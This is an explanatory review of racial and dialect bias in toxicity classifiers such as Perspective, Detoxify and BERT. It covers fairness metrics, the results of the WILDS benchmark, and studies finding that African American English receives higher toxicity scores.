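The drops for race terms are too large to be the effect of those terms alone. If a comment contained several of the ten patterns, GPT-4o tried to remove all of them at once, so an edit could take out "black" and "idiot" together. The 40-point drop for "you" suggests that these joint removals inflate the figures considerably, since the word is hardly that toxic by itself. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each figure as an upper limit on the pattern's own effect.

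In a stricter test on BERT, they removed each pattern while keeping the others. Nine of the ten patterns passed, including all four about race, and only interjections failed. If the test used the same minimum as the main one, a drop of three points, the average effect of a race pattern on its own is between three and about 50 points. This is good evidence that BERT uses race terms, but it gives a poor estimate of how much.

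A human reviewer read 50 edited Civil Comments and judged that 49 had kept their labels, which is consistent with a true rate between 89% and nearly 100%. But a comment can become milder and still be toxic, so some of the drop in its score may be justified. On film reviews, the same procedure produced no meaningful drop for any of the 13 word patterns tested, so editing a text doesn't automatically change a classifier's prediction.

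Most of the comments were probably toxic before they were edited. The average score could fall by 52 points only if it started at 52% or more, well above the share of comments about race that are toxic. The edits therefore mainly show that the classifiers relied on race terms to recognise toxic comments. The comparison of non-toxic comments is better evidence of false positives.

Ravuru and Srivastava also retrained the last layer of each classifier on sets of comments in which every pattern was equally common among toxic and non-toxic comments. They divided the test comments into 16 groups, by eight identities and by label. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with BERT by using human identity labels. BERT's overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

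Before retraining, BERT did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, scoring 59.0%. Its errors there were attacks it had missed, so the improvement from that score doesn't necessarily mean fewer false positives on comments about Black people.

The effect on harmless comments is clearer with a second retraining method, which used a simple model to account for the patterns so that BERT benefited less from learning them. Compared with simpler pattern lists used in the same method, the UNMASK patterns made BERT more accurate on non-toxic comments about all eight groups but less accurate on toxic ones. Some of the largest gains were on non-toxic comments about Black people. The worked example has the same trade-off, since without the group's name the classifier stops flagging the 800 harmless comments but misses 100 toxic ones.

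## Measuring the errors on comments about Black people

A toxicity classifier can be right about 92% of comments and still do badly on comments about Black people, because such comments are rare. In CivilComments-WILDS, the benchmark made from Civil Comments, 4,872 of the 133,782 test comments mention Black people, and 3,335 of those are labeled non-toxic. Flagging all 3,335 as toxic, rather than none of them, would lower a classifier's overall accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points.

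About 11% of the comments with identity ratings are toxic, so a program that never flags anything is right about 89% of the time. An accuracy of 92% is only about three percentage points better.

Accuracy can mislead even when it is calculated separately for each group. A program that never flags anything would be 68% accurate on comments about Black people and 91% accurate on comments about Christians, although it treats both identically and has no false positives. The accuracies differ only because a larger share of the comments about Black people are labeled toxic. A useful measure has to count errors on harmless comments separately from errors on toxic ones.

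### AUC and its three versions

**AUC** (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it suits a service like Perspective, whose users each choose their own.

Like overall accuracy, a single AUC for all comments can hide a problem with a small group. Borkan and colleagues therefore separate the comments that mention a group (the subgroup) from all the others (the background) and calculate three AUCs.

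| Measure | Toxic comments from | Harmless comments from | Meaning of a low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | The classifier confuses toxic and harmless comments about the group |
| Harmless-subgroup AUC | Background | Subgroup | Harmless comments about the group score too high, so false positives are likely |
| Toxic-subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Background | Toxic comments about the group score too low, so the classifier is likely to miss them |

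Borkan and colleagues call the two mixed measures BPSN ("background positive, subgroup negative") and BNSP ("background negative, subgroup positive"), where "positive" means toxic.

Nine invented comments are enough to work out all three by hand.

| Score | Comment | Mentions Black people | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (an insult aimed at Black people) | Yes | Toxic |
| 0.8 | (a claim that Black people are stupid) | Yes | Toxic |
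| 0.7 | "You're an idiot." | No | Toxic |
| 0.6 | "As a Black woman, I disagree." | Yes | Harmless |
| 0.5 | "What a stupid article." | No | Toxic |
| 0.4 | "The city elected its first Black mayor in November." | Yes | Harmless |
| 0.3 | "I disagree with the mayor." | No | Harmless |
| 0.2 | "The trains were late again." | No | Harmless |
| 0.1 | "Thanks for the link." | No | Harmless |

Four toxic and five harmless comments make 20 pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment. The classifier scores the toxic comment higher in 19 of them, for an overall AUC of 0.95. In the other pair, it scores the harmless "As a Black woman, I disagree" above the toxic "What a stupid article".

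The subgroup AUC uses only the comments about Black people. Both toxic comments score higher than both harmless ones, so all 4 pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 1.0. The toxic-subgroup AUC compares the same two toxic comments with the three harmless comments on other subjects. All 6 pairs are in the right order, so this AUC is also 1.0. The harmless-subgroup AUC compares "You're an idiot" and "What a stupid article" with the two harmless comments about Black people. Only 3 of those 4 pairs are in the right order, so this AUC is 0.75.

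A threshold of 0.35 would classify all five background comments correctly, but it would also flag both harmless comments about Black people. The subgroup AUC of 1.0 does not reflect this, because it only shows that *some* threshold works for comments about Black people, in this case 0.7. A website normally uses one threshold for all comments. This is part of the reason CivilComments-WILDS does not use subgroup AUCs.

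Even the harmless-subgroup AUC can miss a problem. If "As a Black woman, I disagree" scored 0.45 instead of 0.6, every toxic comment would outscore every harmless one and all three AUCs would be 1.0. The threshold of 0.35 would still flag both harmless comments about Black people. To detect such smaller shifts, Borkan and colleagues add a measure called the average equality gap. For harmless comments it is

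½ − the chance that a harmless background comment outscores a harmless subgroup comment

A gap of 0 means neither set tends to score higher. The maximum, 0.5, means every harmless comment about the group scores higher than all the harmless comments not about the group, as in the table of nine. Toxic comments have a matching gap.

### What the audit of Perspective found

Borkan and colleagues applied these measures to two versions of Perspective's toxicity model, the original and one that Jigsaw had retrained to reduce bias. Their first test set had about 77,000 sentences, made by inserting 50 identity terms into simple templates. Half were toxic, and the templates were meant to make the right label obvious whichever term was inserted.

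| Term | Harmless-subgroup AUC, original version | Average equality gap, harmless sentences | Chance that a harmless sentence with the term outscores one without it (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.50 | nearly 100% |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.48 | 98% |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.47 | 97% |
| black | 0.99 | 0.26 | 76% |
| african american | 1.00 | −0.05 | 45% |

The model usually scored harmless sentences containing "homosexual" as more toxic than toxic sentences about other groups. The word "black" also raised the scores of harmless sentences, but almost never above those of toxic ones. The term "african american" refers to the same people and didn't raise scores at all, so the model was reacting to the word "black" itself. This may be because people use "black" in insults far more often than "african american".

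Judged by the templates alone, race seemed a minor problem compared with sexuality. It also seemed minor when Goyal and colleagues calculated the harmless-subgroup AUC for the model trained on their control pool's votes. The model was weak on "gay", "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim", but not on "black".

On real comments from Civil Comments, Borkan and colleagues found lower AUCs than on the templates and larger differences between groups. Both versions of Perspective tended to score harmless comments about identity too high. The skew towards toxicity was strongest for comments about Black, gay or lesbian, and Jewish people, and weakest for those about men, Christians and Asian people. In the original version, the problem was worse in comments under 100 characters.

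Most of this ranking follows the base rates, as one would expect of a model that treats a group's name as evidence of toxicity.

Templates probably understate the errors on race because they leave out proxy features such as the word "police". But some of the extra bias measured on real comments may come from their labels, which depend on a few raters, whereas template sentences are written to be toxic or harmless. Wrong labels make a good ranking look worse. Comparing groups within the real comments is therefore more reliable than comparing real comments with templates, but it can still mislead because raters disagree more about comments that mention an identity.

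*Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection* used other models and nine identity groups, and it also found the most bias for Black and gay people, with white people close behind. However, the groups in its results differ mainly in the toxic-subgroup AUC, and it concludes that the models scored comments about these groups too low, which is the opposite error. Accidentally swapping the two mixed measures would produce this reversal. This explanation is only a guess, but the WILDS results also point to scores that are too high.

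### Worst-group accuracy in WILDS

CivilComments-WILDS measures errors at a fixed threshold on comments that mention any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. It splits the comments for each identity into toxic and harmless, which makes 16 groups. Accuracy on a harmless group is 100% minus the false positive rate, and accuracy on a toxic group is the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches. The lowest of the 16 accuracies is the classifier's **worst-group accuracy**.

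The groups overlap, so a comment that mentions Black women counts under both Black and female. All comments on a given article are in the same data split, so a classifier can't score well by memorizing an argument from its training data.

Ordinary training minimises the average penalty over all comments. In the benchmark's own tests, DistilBERT models trained this way had an average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with BERT in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* and got 92.5% and 58.1%. They conclude that ordinary training achieves its high average by exploiting the correlation between toxicity and mentions of certain groups.

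That explanation is plausible, but the 56% figure doesn't prove it and isn't the accuracy on harmless comments about Black people. The weakest results under ordinary training were on toxic comments. For example, the model flagged only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention other religions. Over-flagging identity terms wouldn't cause a classifier to miss these comments, but it might miss some if it had learned that mentions of certain groups usually appear in civil comments.

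The benchmark's figures for harmless comments about each group come from a different set of models. These models were trained to keep the average penalty as low on toxic comments as on harmless ones, even though harmless comments are far more numerous. This makes a classifier more likely to flag comments of every kind, so ordinary training would probably produce lower false positive rates than those below.

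| Group mentioned | Harmless comments wrongly flagged | Toxic comments caught | Share of flags that were correct (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 27.8% | 79.6% | 57% |
| White | 26.6% | 78.8% | 54% |
| LGBTQ | 24.0% | 73.7% | 54% |
| Muslim | 19.3% | 72.1% | 53% |
| Other religions | 12.6% | 72.0% | 50% |
| Male | 11.6% | 75.1% | 54% |
| Female | 10.0% | 73.7% | 54% |
| Christian | 7.4% | 69.2% | 49% |

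Harmless comments about Black people had the highest false positive rate, nearly four times the rate for comments about Christians. On average, the models wrongly flagged about 927 of the 3,335 harmless comments about Black people. The rate for comments about white people was almost the same, and the difference of 1.2 points is smaller than the usual variation between training runs. The models seem to have flagged too many harmless comments about race in general, not only those about Black people.

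The models also caught a larger share of toxic comments about Black people than of those about any other group. They seem to give higher scores to both toxic and harmless comments when the comments are about Black people, which agrees with the audit of Perspective. If they were simply worse at telling the two kinds apart, they should have missed more attacks as well as flagging more harmless remarks.

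Borkan and colleagues found that harmless comments about Jewish people are among the worst affected. The benchmark can't test this finding because it combines those comments with ones about Hindus, Buddhists, atheists and others. The combined group has a fairly low false positive rate, which would hide a high rate for comments about Jewish people.

Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, reports that a classifier was right about only 44.0% of harmless comments that mention Black people and wrongly flagged the other 56%. This was the lowest accuracy for any group in the test, compared with 60.1% for harmless comments about Muslims.

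The paper is new but uses an old type of classifier, a logistic model with one weight for each of up to 50,000 words and two-word phrases. It can't interpret a sentence as a whole. Its training gave toxic comments extra weight to make up for their rarity, which raises false positives for every group. The 44% is good evidence that counting words works badly for comments about race, but it doesn't indicate how a language model of 2026 would perform. The newer models that Wang and Song tested on short sentences had far smaller gaps between groups.

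### Why two standards of fairness conflict

In the WILDS table, 57% of the flags on comments about Black people were correct, compared with 49% for comments about Christians. Judged by the share of flags that are correct, the classifiers show no bias against comments about Black people, but their false positive rates show a severe one. Both measures use the same predictions and labels.

They differ because of the base rates. Let *b* be the base rate of a set of comments, *c* the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches and *r* the share of its flags that are correct. In a set of N comments, there are N × b × c correct flags. For every correct flag there are (1 − r)/r wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of harmless comments, N × (1 − b), gives

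false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × c × (1 − r)/r

The first term is the ratio of toxic to harmless comments. In the WILDS test set, it is 0.46 for comments about Black people (1,537 to 3,335) and 0.10 for comments about Christians (1,260 to 12,101). If a classifier catches the same share of toxic comments in both sets, and the same share of its flags are correct in both, its false positive rate must be 4.4 times as high for comments about Black people. The only exceptions are a classifier that flags no harmless comments and one that catches no toxic comments.

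A classifier could have equal false positive rates and equally reliable flags across groups if it caught very different shares of the toxic comments about each group. To match the figures for comments about Christians (a 7.4% false positive rate, with 49% of flags correct), it would have to catch only about 16% of toxic comments about Black people instead of 80%.

The same conflict affects scores before anyone sets a threshold. Scores are equally reliable across groups if, for example, 30% of the comments that score 0.3 are toxic, whichever group they mention. Each group's average score must then equal its base rate, which is about 0.32 for comments about Black people and 0.09 for comments about Christians. If toxic comments average 0.6 in both groups, harmless comments must average 0.18 when they mention Black people and 0.04 when they mention Christians.

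*Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020) gives slightly different base rates, 28% for comments about Black people and 11% for comments overall. At these rates, a classifier whose flags were equally reliable for both would still have a false positive rate about three times as high for comments about Black people as for comments overall.

Borkan and colleagues define bias in a way that is close to equality of odds, a standard that requires a classifier to have the same error rates in every group, catching the same share of toxic comments and wrongly flagging the same share of harmless ones. Their AUCs don't change with the proportion of toxic comments in a group, so they make no allowance for different base rates. In the earlier worked example of 2,000 comments, the scores of 11% and 4% were accurate for both sets, yet the harmless-subgroup AUC was only 0.5, which counts as severe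 bias by this measure.

### The case for each standard

The argument for equal false positive rates is that people who write harmless comments should not face a higher risk of being flagged because of their subject, since they can't control how many others are rude about it. If a website automatically deletes flagged comments, the WILDS figures mean that a harmless comment about Black people is almost four times as likely to be deleted as a harmless comment about Christians. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* similarly objects to classifiers that flag comments about certain groups more often than equally toxic comments about others.

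However, if a site equalised the rates by raising the same classifier's threshold for comments about Black people, more attacks on Black people would get through. The site could instead wrongly flag more comments about Christians, but that would help nobody. The rates can also differ for a legitimate reason. If harmless comments about race are more often borderline, even a classifier that judges each comment purely on its wording will make more mistakes on them.

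Equal reliability matters more to people who use the scores. If a Perspective score of 0.7 meant that seven readers in ten objected to a comment about Christians but only four in ten to one about Black people, moderators would have to adjust the score according to the subject. Equally reliable scores also let a site apply one policy to everyone. If it removes comments with at least an 80% chance of being toxic, people attacked for being Black get the same protection as people attacked for being Christian.

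A classifier can meet this standard even if its scores don't separate harmless comments from toxic ones. In the worked example, the 11% score was correct as an average for 900 comments but didn't show which of them were toxic.

False positive rates seem the better guide when software removes or hides comments automatically, because a wrong flag does immediate harm. When flags only set the order in which a moderator reads comments, reliability matters more, since the moderator can still approve a harmless comment. Even so, a high false positive rate makes harmless comments about race wait longer for approval.

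A more accurate classifier would make the choice less important. If it caught 90% of toxic comments and 95% of its flags were correct, its false positive rate would be 2.2% for comments about Black people and 0.5% for comments about Christians. The first rate would still be 4.4 times the second, but the gap would shrink from about 20 percentage points to less than two. Today's classifiers may also fail both standards at once, as the one Surana tested seemed to.

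### Raters' mistakes and authors' race

Every figure here, except those from the template tests, is calculated as if the raters' labels were correct. If a tenth of the toxic labels on comments about Black people in WILDS were mistakes, and the classifiers flagged all of those comments as toxic, the real false positive rate would be 31% rather than 28%, because the 154 mislabelled comments would count as false positives instead of correct flags.

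Toxic comments mislabeled as harmless make the classifiers look worse than they are. Goyal and colleagues' control raters saw nothing toxic in the crime-story comment that ended "Jus' sayin'", so a classifier that flagged this attack on Black people would be marked as making a false positive. If 5% of the comments about Black people that are labeled harmless are attacks like this one, and the classifiers flag 80% of those attacks, about one in seven of the apparent false positives is correct.

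Borkan and colleagues offer template sentences and the number of raters per comment as safeguards against unreliable labels. The templates avoid the raters' mistakes but leave out most of what makes real comments about race difficult. The number of raters is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because most comments had only four and raters can misread a comment in the same way.

The measures also can't show whether a classifier makes more mistakes on comments *by* Black people, because they sort comments by the identities mentioned, not by who wrote them. If Black commenters write about race more often than others, they probably receive more than their share of these false positives, but the data can't confirm this.

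## African American English and the toxicity score

A toxicity classifier can treat Black writers unfairly even when nobody mentions race. If it gives higher scores to African American English, it will flag more harmless comments written in that dialect. Several teams have found such a gap, but mostly in classifiers trained on tweets. Fewer have tested Perspective or models trained on Jigsaw's comments, and they used tweets, film reviews and interviews because the Jigsaw files have no column for dialect.

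### AAE in writing

AAE has grammatical forms that standard American English lacks, as four harmless sentences show. One form is the habitual *be* in "She be working late on Fridays". Another is *been* for something that began long ago, as in "I been knowing that" ("I have known that for a long time"), an example from *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (Harris, Halevy and colleagues, 2022). AAE speakers can also leave out *is* and *are*, as in "She at the library studying", and use two negatives for one negation, as in "I ain't bothering nobody". Both of these examples come from *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025).

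Online, many people also spell AAE the way it sounds, with "iont" for "I don't" and "talmbout" for "talking about". A classifier can react to these spellings as well as to the grammar.

### Estimating dialect from text and place

Because Twitter doesn't record its users' race or dialect, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) started from location in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They took 59.2 million casual tweets with coordinates attached, sent in 2013 by 2.8 million people in the United States. They matched each tweet to its Census block group, an area of about 600 to 3,000 residents, and recorded the shares of residents who were Black, white, Hispanic and Asian. They then averaged those shares over each user's tweets to get a rough profile of the user's neighbourhood.

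Their model then sorts every word of every tweet into one of four categories, one for each group. The chance that a word belongs to a category is proportional to

how common the word is in that category × (number of the tweet's other words in that category + 10 × the group's share of the author's neighbourhood)

The 10 sets how much the neighbourhood counts. The program repeats this calculation 300 times for the whole collection, so that word frequencies and tweets gradually adjust to each other. A tweet's AAE estimate is the share of its words that end up in the category for Black neighbourhoods.

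"Iont" is 931 times as common in the African American English (AAE) category as in the others. If the tweet's author lives in a neighbourhood that is 10% Black, the odds that "iont" belongs to the AAE category are 931 × 0.1/0.9, or about 103 to 1, ignoring the tweet's other words. A word that is equally common in every category still has a 10% chance of belonging to the AAE category. The same person can therefore write one tweet that counts as AAE and another that doesn't.

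Blodgett and colleagues checked the results against features linguists had already described. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as common in the Black-aligned category as elsewhere, and 13 were at least 100 times as common. Habitual *be* appeared 12 times as often in tweets by people who mostly used Black-aligned language as in tweets by those who mostly used white-aligned language.

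The estimate clearly picks up AAE, but it is crude for a single tweet. In examples Ghimire prints from the collection, "Smh" ("shaking my head") gets an AAE estimate of 90% although it has no grammar, and a tweet with the football chant "Roll Tide Roll!!!" gets a white-aligned estimate of 97.5%. Most later studies still rely on this model, usually with a cut-off of 80%.

### Labels and false positives in two Twitter datasets

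Sap, Card and colleagues applied the dialect model to two collections of tweets, neither from Jigsaw, in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), which preceded their study of raters' attitudes. Crowd workers had rated the tweets in both collections. Thomas Davidson's team published the first in 2017, with 24,783 tweets sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither. Antigoni-Maria Founta's team published the second in 2018, with about 100,000 tweets sorted into hateful, abusive, spam and normal.

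In the Davidson tweets, the AAE estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" but at −0.06 with "hate speech", so those raters tended to call AAE tweets offensive rather than hateful. The 0.42 correlation accounts for about 18% of the variance in the "offensive" label, which is a lot for a measure of dialect that ignores what a tweet means. In the Founta tweets, the estimate correlated at 0.36 with "abusive" and 0.14 with "hateful".

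Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each collection and counted its false positives.

| Training data | Wrong label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The first classifier labeled nearly half of the inoffensive AAE tweets offensive. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for AAE tweets (94.3%) than for white-aligned ones (87.5%), presumably because raters had labeled most of the AAE tweets in this collection offensive and the classifier did the same. The Founta classifier also mislabeled tweets as "normal", and did so for 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that raters had put in another category, compared with 4.2% of the AAE tweets.

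These rates take the raters' labels as correct, so the real gap may be wider if raters wrongly called harmless AAE tweets offensive.

Sap and colleagues then ran both classifiers on two sets of tweets from outside the training data. One was the Blodgett collection. The other came from 374 Black and 3,184 white survey participants who had reported their race and Twitter accounts. The table gives the average probability that each classifier assigned to its main toxic category.

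| Tweets | Davidson classifier, offensive | Founta classifier, abusive |
|---|---|---|
| AAE | 38.7% | 24.6% |
| White-aligned | 18.5% | 11.4% |
| Black authors, self-reported | 20.0% | 10.8% |
| White authors, self-reported | 13.5% | 7.4% |

The ratio is about 2.1 for dialect and 1.5 for the author's race. The smaller gap by race is to be expected, since many Black users write most of their tweets in standard English. Across individual tweets, the AAE estimate had a correlation of only 0.21 with having a Black author.

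Nobody had rated these tweets for toxicity, so strictly the table shows unequal scores rather than unequal errors. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects.

### Telling raters about the dialect

Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets from the two collections to test whether raters misjudge AAE because they don't recognise it. One group of workers saw only the tweet. The second also saw the dialect the software had inferred, and the third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. Five workers in each group judged each tweet.

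| Information shown with the tweet | "Yes, offensive to someone" | "Yes, offensive to me" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced the judgement that a tweet could offend someone. Only the author's race significantly reduced workers' own offence.

However, besides a fact about the author, the workers received instructions saying that certain words are usually less toxic when minorities use them, with two examples that are harmless in AAE. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may just have followed this hint or wanted not to seem prejudiced. The experiment is good evidence that labels on AAE tweets depend on what raters know about the dialect, but weaker evidence that the lower figures are correct, because no AAE speakers judged the same tweets as a check.

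### Five Twitter datasets

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, repeated the comparison on five collections, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. The other three came from Jennifer Golbeck's team, from Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy, and from Waseem alone. Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases on each collection, then ran all five classifiers on 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly write Black-aligned language and 14.5 million by people who mostly write white-aligned language.

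| Training data | Category | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
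| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Founta | Spam | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.9 |

The racism category is the exception, but the classifier rarely assigned it, and most of the training tweets labelled racist were attacks on Muslims. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled the Waseem tweets, but choosing raters for their commitment didn't prevent the gap. The classifier trained on their labels marked Black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones.

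The spam figure is odd because swearing, which might explain why a classifier labels a tweet abusive, doesn't obviously explain why it labels one spam. The Founta classifier may have learned what "normal" tweets look like mostly from other kinds of English, and so spread AAE tweets across the other categories. Of the workers who labelled the Founta training tweets, 48% were in Venezuela, and Davidson and colleagues question whether all of them knew English well enough, let alone AAE.

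### Perspective and models trained on Jigsaw's comments

None of the classifiers described so far in this section was trained on Jigsaw's data, which is typical of research on dialect. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a survey by Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), tabulates studies of bias by dataset. It lists studies of racial bias for four Twitter collections and none for Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, though the table covers only a sample of the literature.

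Sap and colleagues tested Perspective itself in December 2018. Its toxicity scores correlated with the AAE estimate at 0.31 in the Davidson tweets and 0.45 in the Founta tweets. The Davidson and Founta teams had both deliberately collected abusive tweets. The correlation was only 0.06 in random tweets from the Blodgett collection, and the correlation with having a Black author was 0.04 in the survey participants' tweets.

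These last two figures are small and rarely get much attention. About 9% of the survey's participants were Black. If they wrote the same share of the tweets, a correlation of 0.04 means that Black authors' tweets scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on average. If the scores followed a bell curve, a threshold that flags 5% of the other tweets would flag nearly 7% of those by Black authors. The difference is real but much smaller than the one people tend to quote from the same paper, where Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, even though "his ass" can simply mean "him" in AAE.

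In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) tested Perspective again, along with two versions of Detoxify, which Unitary trained on Jigsaw's competition data. The paper includes a few pairs of sentences with the same meaning.

| Sentence | Perspective | Detoxify | Detoxify Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't forget you" | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
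| "Cant fuhgit you" | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| "All my friends on the porch and never in the house" | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same with AAE spellings and a reclaimed slur for "friends" | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The first pair contains no swearing, slurs or mention of a group. Both versions of Detoxify would still flag the second spelling at a threshold of 0.5. Perspective would not, although it scores the second spelling six times as high as the standard one.

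Resende and colleagues counted how many expressions from a dictionary of Black American speech each text contained. Among 500 tweets, a fifth of those without any such expressions scored 0.25 or higher on Perspective, while a fifth of those with at least one scored about 0.55 or higher. The expressions still raised Perspective's scores after adjusting for swearing, parts of speech and several dozen types of vocabulary, though swearing had roughly four times the effect.

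The results for spoken English were mixed. Resende and colleagues compared transcribed interviews with Black speakers and with white speakers from Ohio. After they adjusted for wording, the speaker's race made no significant difference to any tool's scores. The dictionary expressions did make a difference, but they are a doubtful measure of AAE. The white Ohioans used them as often as the Black speakers did, at just under one per sentence, so the list must include many phrases that are common in general English.

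Ghimire tested toxic-bert, a Unitary model trained on the Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw's first competition, on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 white-aligned tweets. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the AAE tweets and 0.15 for the white-aligned tweets. The average "identity hate" score was about nine times as high for the AAE tweets, but both averages were very low (0.046 and 0.005). Half of the AAE tweets scored about 0.05 or less for toxicity, so a minority of high scores produced most of the gap.

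Ghimire assumes that all 20,000 tweets are harmless and so counts every flagged tweet as a false positive. Some surely are not harmless, and the AAE tweets' higher "obscene" scores (0.19 against 0.08) suggest that they contain more swearing. The study is the most direct evidence of a dialect gap in a model trained on Jigsaw's Wikipedia data, but it doesn't separate the effect of dialect from that of swearing.

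For Civil Comments, the best evidence comes from an experiment on text generation. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used the comments to make GPT-2, an early language model, write less toxic text. They then measured its perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next word, on non-toxic tweets in AAE and their equivalents in standard English. Before detoxification, perplexity was already about three times as high for AAE as for standard English. After detoxification with one method at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. The paired tweets had the same content, so differences of topic can't explain the gap. But a model trained on news comments may get worse at AAE simply because those comments contain so little of it, even if every label is right.

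Results for Detoxify may not always hold for Perspective. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports a high correlation of 0.85 between the two tools' scores on tweets, but that still leaves more than a quarter of the variation unshared. The tools can also score nonstandard spellings very differently, as they do with "Cant fuhgit you".

Perspective has also changed since the first tests. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts, about 10,000 had moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way, which roughly halved the toxic total. The correlations from December 2018 therefore describe a model that Jigsaw has since replaced, and nobody will be able to repeat the test after the service closes. Hartmann and colleagues have archived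 Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which later studies of dialect can use.

### Swearing, spelling or grammar?

AAE tweets in these samples contain more swear words and reclaimed slurs than white-aligned tweets. Davidson and colleagues found a particular reclaimed slur in 2.25% of the Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones, and the word "bitch" in 1.7% and 0.5%, respectively. The classifiers may be responding to these words rather than to the dialect.

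Those two words can't explain much of the gap on their own. The classifier trained on the Davidson tweets put 22.2% of Black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned tweets in one of its two toxic categories. It flagged nearly every tweet containing either word. Without those tweets, the rates would be about 19% and 8%, and the gap would shrink from 14 points to 11.

Davidson and colleagues also compared Black-aligned and white-aligned tweets that contained the same word. Most of the differences shrank, and a few reversed. Among tweets with the reclaimed slur, the Davidson classifier classified 58% of the Black-aligned tweets and 65% of the white-aligned tweets as hate speech. Among tweets with "bitch", the Founta classifier classified 7.4% of the Black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of the white-aligned tweets as hate speech.

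Sap and colleagues recalculated the correlations between AAE and the labels, leaving out one word at a time. Nearly all held. The exception was the correlation with "hateful" in the Founta tweets, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without two forms of the reclaimed slur. This check can't rule out swearing as a whole as an explanation, because removing one swear word leaves all the others in place.

Harris and colleagues trained BERT on the Davidson and Founta tweets and ran it on 50,000 tweets with an AAE estimate of at least 90%. In about 6,000 of these, they replaced swear words with milder ones, such as "ass" with "butt".

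| Label | Original wording | Milder wording |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (Davidson) | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Hate speech (Davidson) | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Abusive (Founta) | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hateful (Founta) | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Swear words affect the labels, especially "hateful". But most of the reworded tweets still got a toxic label, including one that said only "Brittany dry butt". Some of these may be real insults, and the rewording was imperfect. In a check of 50 tweets, it removed all the swearing and kept the meaning in 78%. Across all 50,000 tweets, the milder wording would lower the share labelled offensive only from 28.5% to about 24.6%. Harris and colleagues tested no white-aligned tweets, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the gap between dialects comes from swearing.

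Harris and colleagues then looked at grammar by searching for about 70 phrases such as "I be", "she done" and "ain't nobody". The Davidson classifier labeled 28.3% of tweets with AAE auxiliary verbs offensive, 27.9% of those with the habitual *be* and similar markers, and 28.7% of those with forms like *ain't*, compared with 28.5% of all 50,000 tweets. The researchers conclude that these grammatical features have little to do with the label.

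The test does not support so strong a conclusion. All the tweets were in AAE, and many without the listed phrases will have had other AAE grammar, such as a missing *is*. The comparison shows that tweets with the habitual *be* fare no worse than other AAE tweets, which could be true even if the classifier penalised all of them for their grammar. Isolating the effect of grammar would require scoring hundreds of pairs such as "She at the library studying" and "She is at the library studying". Harris and colleagues list such a direct comparison as future work. Ghimire's demonstration tool offers pairs of this kind, but the benchmark used unmatched tweets.

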